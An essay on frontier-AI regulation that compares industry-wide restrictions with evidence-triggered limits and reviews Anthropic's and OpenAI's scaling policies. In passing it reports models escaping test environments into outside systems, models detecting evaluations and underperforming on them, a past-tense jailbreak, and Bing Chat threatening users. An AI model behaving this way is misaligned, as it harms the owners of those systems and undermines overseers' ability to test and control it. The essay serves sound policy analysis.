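# Industry-Wide Restrictions on Frontier AI Versus Release Limits Triggered by Evidence

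## The two approaches and the terms they use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and developers disagree about how to restrict these models. An industry-wide restriction applies to every developer above a set threshold, whether or not anyone has shown that its model is dangerous. An evidence-triggered limit applies to a particular model and starts only when specified evidence of danger appears. Drug approval is like an industry-wide restriction because no company may sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, while a product recall is like an evidence-triggered limit because it applies to a particular product after evidence of danger appears.

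The choice became pressing in 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, OpenAI disclosed that models in its cybersecurity tests had escaped isolated environments and got into outside systems, and Anthropic later reported several cases of its Claude models reaching other organisations' systems during testing. Proposals in Washington now range from compulsory independent evaluation to a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence), according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

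People who agree that a model is dangerous can still want quite different rules. The phrase "restricting frontier AI" combines three questions: whom a rule covers, when it takes effect, and what it limits.

### Whom, when and what

The threshold in a rule determines whom it covers. Laws usually base it on compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, without testing anything. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed figure for compute or model size, and adds that the frontier shifts with the tools, permissions and operating environments that people give to models. A compute threshold doesn't account for these shifts. A model with access to a command line and the internet can do more than the same model in a chat window, even though its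 training compute is the same. With a capability threshold, however, somebody must measure the capability before the developer knows whether the rule applies.

A rule applies in advance if the developer must satisfy it before training or releasing anything. Otherwise it applies only after a trigger, usually a capability threshold, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as a level of performance or capability that sets off specific safeguards. Risk managers in older industries typically start from an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable, but in frontier AI the capability level mostly replaces that method. This leaves out information about risk. A regulator who knows that a model can find software flaws, for example, still knows little about who will use it or how well the targets can defend themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) try to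 include such information in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from four factors together: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the capability itself and the resilience of society.

Finding evidence of risk requires testing, and developers still do much of the testing of their own models. People in this debate therefore often return to independent confirmation, which means a finding of risk that a body outside the developer's control has made or checked. The most intrusive version is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,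 has promised to admit evaluators on those terms.

A rule may limit training, internal deployment, or release. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without release. It deserves more attention than it gets. The models that got loose in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests, which a rule about release alone would not cover. Internal deployment is also where recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, would happen. People call self-improvement "full" when no human takes part. A company could take it a long way without releasing anything, though how far is unclear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), citing an international scientific review, records significant uncertainty about how developers' internal use of AI affects the pace of further development.

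Release comes in degrees. Under staged access, a developer releases a model to selected users first, or withholds some capabilities from the public. Publishing the weights is the fullest form of release. Tse and colleagues point out that this step is irreversible, while a developer can open a proprietary model at any later date.

### Five measures and their mixtures

The table places five measures in their usual form. A legislature could write most of them differently.

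| Measure | Whom it covers | When it bites | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Every developer above the line | In advance | Training, release or both, depending on the law |
| Mandatory audit | Every developer above the line | In advance, then at intervals | Nothing directly; it produces evidence |
| Waiting period | Every developer above the line | Before each release | Release, for a fixed time |
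| Staged access | Usually one model | On a trigger, such as a test result | Release to the wider public; internal deployment continues |
| Order to withdraw a model | One model | On evidence, usually after release | Release, and internal deployment if the order extends that far |

An audit restricts a developer only if a regulator, board or court acts on the finding. Waiting periods can be voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 asks AI companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. An order to withdraw a model works only while the developer controls the copies. Once the weights are public, the order does not reach people who have already downloaded them. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want evaluation triggers set more conservatively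 for open-weight models than for proprietary ones, where access controls and built-in safeguards reduce some of the risk.

A policy can also combine the two approaches. The most common combination requires every covered developer to test each new model for certain abilities, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons, but restricts only the models that fail. An outside body checks the results. If a model exceeds the threshold, its developer must delay release until the safeguards satisfy that body. The developer of a harmless model therefore pays for little more than the test. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, has a similar structure. All developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain a way to suspend them, and federal officials could intervene against a system that was causing harm.

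Some positions are easier to understand when the axes are considered separately. Giella reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has argued for mandatory monitoring and against a shutdown mechanism. His position would bind developers in advance but deny the government its most direct limit on a single system.

Under a mixed design, the two sides can still disagree about how strict the pass mark should be. If most frontier models fail, the rule works as an industry-wide restriction, and if nearly every model passes, it adds little but paperwork. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on what the test compares a model with.

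### Marginal risk

The usual comparison is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If R₀ is the expected harm over some period without the model and R₁ is the expected harm with it, marginal risk is R₁ − R₀. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate it. The analyst takes a scenario, such as a cyberattack, and uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate the value each parameter would have without language models. The analyst then estimates how much the models add.

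*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers focus on this difference, that is, on whether large AI models bring risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. This is sensible, because withholding a model protects nobody if a would-be attacker can get the same help from a search engine. However, the difference has to be measured in absolute terms, not as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

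R₀ is hard to define because it could describe a world without AI, a world with competitors' current models, or one that also includes the company's own earlier releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves the choice open but warns that if a company may also count the models it expects from competitors, each company can justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

Judging a new model's risk against that of existing models is dangerous in itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the practice could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises total risk by no more than 10% over the level earlier models have already produced. After ten such models, total risk could reach about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1 to the tenth power). With an absolute cap on each increase,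 total risk could still grow, but only linearly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk across the whole ecosystem rises undetected.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a stated year, would end the drift. But it would also become outdated, and a regulator might then block a model whose abilities anyone can already download. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no ordinary baseline, because the harm does not exist without the AI. Marginal risk is therefore better suited to arguments about criminals and terrorists than to arguments about runaway systems.

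### The case for each approach

People who want to bind every frontier developer in advance argue mainly from timing and competition. Some harms are irreversible, and a limit triggered by evidence may take effect only after the damage. The evidence may also get harder to collect. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their actions harder to explain. A common rule also protects a careful company from losing ground to a careless one, which a limit on one firm's model cannot do. This view is common among AI safety advocates and Democrats in Congress, and has some support inside the industry, including from people who want to slow development altogether. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for "a single set of global principles and standards",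 according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

The main argument for waiting is that early rules may restrict the wrong models, because lawmakers must guess which ones are dangerous before they have evidence. Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small developers and academic researchers. Large firms can afford these costs and can lobby over the details, which invites regulatory capture, where firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A country that delays its AI development may also lose ground to a rival that does not. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump constantly makes this argument about China. Free-market groups and much of the Trump administration lean towards waiting. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity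 for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favours "light-touch regulation" aimed at core concerns. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Some in this camp want no binding rules at all, which is a different position from wanting limits that take effect once there is evidence of danger.

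### The position in December 2026

The administration's main answer to the year's incidents is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies undertook to build four layers of control, which Business Standard describes in detail:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
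- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes the problems.

On the three axes, the accord covers its six corporate signatories, applies in advance, and sets no test result at which a company must stop training or hold back a model. It names no common auditor or test method, and MercoPress notes that it sets no consequences for breaches. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety". The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought this much better than each company grading its own. Trump called the accord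 "morally binding". Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the signatories accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards and a first board review. Because each company hires its own auditor, it is unclear how much independent confirmation the audits will provide.

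Congress may want more than this. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats to 173 Republican in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will chair the committees and be able to issue subpoenas, but they are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and his administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates. The National Law Review therefore expects hearings and targeted measures before any comprehensive statute, unless there is a major incident. Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, with proposals ranging from federal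 technical standards to a bank-style charter for AI firms. Congress has also not settled whether federal law will override state AI laws (preemption), so the state laws still apply.

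## When it pays to wait for evidence

Governments that regulate AI before its dangers are clear may choose rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". The report, a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, makes no policy recommendations, but it explains why the dilemma is worse for AI than for most technologies. The best models improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

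Most scholars who argue for waiting want governments to collect evidence in the meantime and postpone only the costly restrictions.

### The argument for waiting

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by the Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, makes a well-known version of the case for waiting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes and criticises its central demand that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Bommasani's group wants research on the marginal risk of AI for each kind of harm, and a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions in society. Such a blueprint would let people who disagree about whether models will soon help amateurs make a pathogen agree now on what to do if tests show that the models can.

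More evidence is worth waiting for only if it can settle the question. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think it can for the most extreme risks. They compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Observation is unlikely to settle a 10% forecast of nuclear war in the next decade, because that depends on what people will do. On this view the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero, and research could show whether it is.

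However, some evidence about AI comes only from building and using more capable models, whereas astronomers can measure an asteroid without bringing it closer. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses this problem with a formal model in which society learns about a technology both by waiting and by doing. Waiting delays benefits that people want sooner, and doing is risky because the technology is irreversible. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on development that changes as people learn. It proves that this mechanism is robust to differences in how the firm learns and what it wants, which matters because a regulator rarely knows either.

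*Technology Speed Limits* also judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling taught researchers a great deal and caused no significant harm. This is a fair point about 2023 but a weaker guide to the next models, given the escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a further reason for restraint, which concerns legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licensing law therefore needs a stronger justification than a research grant, even if both aim at the same danger. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they list three features that raise the bar for a government measure:

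- it acts on harm that officials anticipate and nobody has yet demonstrated;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

These tests don't all favour evidence-triggered limits. A statute that delayed every frontier release would have the first two features but not the third. An emergency order against one model might rest on good evidence and still bypass the legislature.

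### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can protect society while waiting for evidence by building resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. For biological attacks, this means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, since an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library. For cyberattacks, it means finding and fixing flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids as well as technology companies.

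They prefer this to restricting models partly because they expect restricted capabilities to spread anyway. The core techniques are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available models trail frontier models by a few months at most. If a release limit delays access by only a few months, most of the protection must come from other measures. They also point to earlier tools that found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested.

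They acknowledge that some of their resilience measures suit one view of AI better than the other. Incident reporting, early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers would help under either view. Encouraging open-weight models would make the means of defence more widely available if AI remains an ordinary technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

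The weakness of relying on resilience is that the measures may not be put in place or may not work. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI risks. They also find that spending is small. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems total up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming, and that for a period in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major commercial websites.

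These concessions give some support to short delays. A six-month delay is valuable if hospitals need that long to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, saying that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They object to relying on restrictions as the main defence, and to restrictions that have no stated limit.

### The argument against making evidence a precondition

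Casper and colleagues reply that someone has to collect the evidence, and that the companies that hold most of it have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers often advise companies not to write about dangers in documents that a court could later obtain. A government that waits for evidence may therefore wait a long time unless it requires someone to record it.

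A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect warnings. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. This history is a reason to examine who is asking for delay, but it doesn't show that a particular request is wrong.

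Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

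This also explains why they defend compute thresholds, even though compute is a poor proxy for danger. If a threshold only determines who must register, a mistake only makes a harmless company fill in some forms. They call this burden practically negligible, which is plausible for registration but less so for an independent audit, which a small developer may struggle to afford. They reply that process rules are still far lighter than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work.

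The two sides are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also want "evidence-seeking policies", and Bommasani's group also calls for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that the group gives regulators no particular role. The two sides still disagree about whether governments should restrict release before the evidence is available.

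Whether to wait for evidence depends partly on how much tests can reveal. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do afterwards. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability during evaluations. Researchers have also got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

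Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe an older example in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing but didn't help in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and other cautious institutions adopt AI slowly. It is equally a warning to regulators who plan to restrict only the models that fail a test.

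If tests are this unreliable, a government might instead make developers prove that their models are safe. This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of certainty should not prevent action against serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends the strong form by arguing that the party creating a threat should bear the burden of proof, because it often holds most of the information about that threat. Judge Weeramantry made this argument in a dissent at the International Court of Justice, when New Zealand asked the court to continue its case over French nuclear tests. The weaker form of the principle permits a government to act under uncertainty but does not oblige it to.

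The reasoning about information fits AI companies well, but developers do not fully understand their own models. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. If a regulator demanded such assurances, the strong form would amount to a ban on frontier models. The weak form avoids this, but it does not help a government decide when a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

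Developers have already applied a milder version to themselves. In 2025 several could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. They acted without proof of danger, but adding safeguards meant giving up far less than withholding the models would have.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. All the numbers in it are invented.

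Suppose developers release ten frontier models a year, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. On average, 0.5 of them are dangerous and 9.5 are safe. A dangerous release causes $H billion of harm. Delaying a release costs $1bn in lost benefits and, if the model is dangerous, prevents 90% of the harm.

Under a uniform delay, the regulator holds back all ten models, which costs $10bn. The 0.5 dangerous models still cause 10% of their harm, which is 0.5 × 0.1 × H = 0.05H. The total yearly cost is **10 + 0.05H**.

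Under a trigger, the regulator delays only the models that a test flags. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The regulator then delays 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 dangerous models and 9.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 safe ones, at a cost of $0.875bn. The 0.4 dangerous models it catches still cause 10% of their harm, or 0.04H, and the 0.1 it misses cause all of their harm, or 0.1H. The total is **0.875 + 0.14H**.

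The two rules cost the same when 10 + 0.05H = 0.875 + 0.14H, which gives an H of about $101bn. The trigger costs less than the uniform delay when H is below that figure and more when H is above it.

If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the regulator delays 0.25 dangerous models and the same 0.475 safe ones, at a cost of $0.725bn. The models the test catches cause 0.025H of harm and those it misses cause 0.25H, so the total is 0.725 + 0.275H. The break-even falls to 9.275 ÷ 0.225, or about $41bn. The table adds a better test for comparison.

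| Dangerous models caught | Yearly cost of the trigger ($bn) | Uniform delay is cheaper once H exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.725 + 0.275H | about $41bn |
| 80% | 0.875 + 0.14H | about $101bn |
| 95% | 0.95 + 0.0725H | about $402bn |

With no rule, the yearly cost is 0.5H. The trigger with the 80% test costs less than this once H exceeds about $2.4bn, while a uniform delay costs less only once H exceeds about $22bn. Between those two values, the trigger is better than no rule, but a uniform delay is worse.

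The general formula shows which numbers matter most. Let D be the cost of a delay, p the chance that a model is dangerous, e the share of harm that a delay removes, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. The break-even harm is

H* = D × [1 − ps − (1 − p)f] ÷ [p × e × (1 − s)].

The break-even does not depend on the number of releases, which cancels out. The share of dangerous models that the test misses, 1 − s, is in the denominator, so it has a large effect on the break-even. False alarms matter much less. If the 80% test wrongly flagged 20% of safe models instead of 5%, the break-even would fall only from $101bn to about $86bn. Doubling the chance of danger to 10% would roughly halve the $101bn figure, to about $49bn.

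The case for triggers depends most on the test's detection rate, which is hard to check in advance because a regulator may discover that a test missed a dangerous model only after the model has done harm. Two people who agree on the size of the harm could still choose different rules because they trust the tests differently. If H is $50bn, the uniform delay costs $12.5bn a year, while the trigger costs about $7.9bn with the 80% test and about $14.5bn with the 50% test.

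### What the example leaves out

The example counts harm only from release onward. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of open-weight systems, also subtracts the harm that accumulates before release. The 2026 escapes from test environments are one case of such harm. If that harm is the same under both rules, the break-even point stays the same, but the totals overstate how much each rule protects the public.

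It also assumes that no rival releases an equally dangerous model during the delay. If foreign developers, whom neither rule binds, do release one, and a delay therefore removes 30% of the harm instead of 90%, the break-even triples to about $304bn because the uniform delay prevents much less harm for its $10bn. Competition can instead favor the uniform delay if the rivals are domestic, because a uniform law would bind them but a trigger that one company had adopted for its own models would not. If the law still removed 90% of the harm from a delayed model and the company's trigger removed only 30%, the uniform delay would be cheaper once H exceeded about $28bn.

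The case for waiting is stronger when a mistake can be undone. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes that research and development is irreversible, since people who have learnt to build a bomb will always know how. But releasing a model that stays on its developer's servers is partly reversible, because the developer can withdraw it. If withdrawal halved the harm from every dangerous release, the break-even would double to about $203bn, which would favour waiting. This does not apply to open-weight models, because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

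The $1bn cost for each delay omits the effect on competition. If repeated delays drove smaller developers out, customers would have fewer models to choose from, and more products would depend on the same few. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a flaw in one model could then affect all of these products at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In the example, each $1bn a year of such losses under the uniform delay would raise the break-even by about $11bn.

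The value of a delay also depends on how developers use it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge reduces the hazard, but developers build it with the same compute that advances the frontier. A delay is therefore worth more if they spend it on safety research than if they spend it preparing the next model.

The last omission is the most serious. The calculation requires a finite value for H and a known chance of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI risk because forecasters lack both a set of similar past events and a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If H stands for human extinction and has no upper limit, the uniform delay is always better than an imperfect trigger. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban is better than the uniform delay, which still leaves 10% of the harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development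 Deadlines* considers rules that fix one outcome and leave the uncertainty in another. For example, a government could set a ceiling on risk and let the length of the delay vary. It would not need to assign a value to catastrophe, but it would still need a way to tell whether a model was below the ceiling.

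## Anthropic's scaling policy, which binds one company

Anthropic has applied an evidence-triggered limit to itself since September 2023, under a voluntary framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, which binds no other company. It was the first such framework published by any developer, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. The largest revision, in February 2026, removed a promise to pause.

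### The if-then commitment

Under an if-then commitment, if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have stated safeguards in place before going further. The company doesn't have to restrict harmless models or predict when a dangerous one will arrive.

The 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep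 running without human help.

Anthropic promised two kinds of safeguard for ASL-3 models, covering training and internal use as well as release. Containment measures, mainly security against theft of the model's weights, had to be in place before training. Deployment measures, such as having experts try to extract dangerous help from the model, had to be in place before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff.

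A developer can overshoot a threshold between tests, so Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. It also planned to design the tests to trigger well before the real danger point. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a new test and resume training. Otherwise it would keep training paused until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

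These steps rested on Anthropic's general pledge to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the pledge perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Anthropic also refused to count its rivals' models in the baseline for marginal risk, so a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make it acceptable for Claude to pose one. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

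Version 2.0 (October 2024) required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, rather than rely on a fixed set of tests. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments to six months, because the shorter interval had left Anthropic's staff little time to improve the tests. Version 2.0 widened the exception as well. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

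### The trigger of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having confirmed that any model was dangerous. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security for the model weights. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had come to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

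Anthropic says it added the safeguards at reasonable cost, so a false alarm would not have mattered much. In terms of the earlier worked example, a trigger that takes effect whenever danger cannot be ruled out should miss fewer dangerous models and flag more safe ones. That trade is good if a flag means extra classifiers, but much worse if it means a pause of several months.

Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but an outside regulator might have wanted to examine it before the change took effect.

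The same ambiguity later appeared in tests of whether Claude could automate AI research. The policy then in force required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if that model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic has since revised that definition twice.

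### What version 3.0 dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) drops that sentence and separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The harder measures, including security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights, are now in the list for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote these measures but cannot commit to following them alone.

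It still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that meet the new research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
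- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has adequate safeguards. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it is in a close race with a careless rival. Its 2023 policy required a pause in that situation except in an extreme emergency. Anthropic has also reversed its position on marginal risk, and can now justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument.

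Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company may be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone, since the research institute RAND judges that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic describes the underlying difficulty as a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It says this situation had not yet arisen.

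Ambiguity is also a problem for the wider argument for waiting. A month before the change, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued for limited rules now and stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger appeared. But Anthropic had spent two and a half years running tests meant to produce such evidence, and had mostly learned that a model can remain neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous for a long time. A government that waits for clear evidence before adopting stronger rules could wait just as long.

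Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0. They argue that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have damaged public trust in the company. A pause would also, in their view, have been a credible warning to governments, and they doubt that a published report admitting high risk would do the same. They worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic as an excuse. They add that if the underlying problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

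On balance, though, they came to accept the change. They had never thought a pause likely, and the exception for careless rivals had made the pledge conditional since 2024. Keeping the pledge and then invoking the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer a company to admit what it will not do. They also value the addition of a public list of safety goals and of regular Risk Reports that cover some internal models as well as released ones. Both the list and the reports depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

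Anthropic has since softened the wording. Version 3.1, of April 2026, clarified that the company remained free to pause in situations the two promises do not cover. The July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This statement gives the public some idea of Anthropic's intentions, but nobody could show that the company had broken it.

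### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

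When it announced the framework, OpenAI also wrote that if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective (presumably than the rival's).

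Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, paraphrases it as saying that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well. Her version omits the conditions. The requirement to announce an adjustment is a real constraint, since a company that has to admit lowering its standards may prefer to keep them. The condition about overall risk is weaker, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total risk. That makes the condition easiest to meet when the total risk is already high. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met all four conditions.

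### Why one company's promise is fragile

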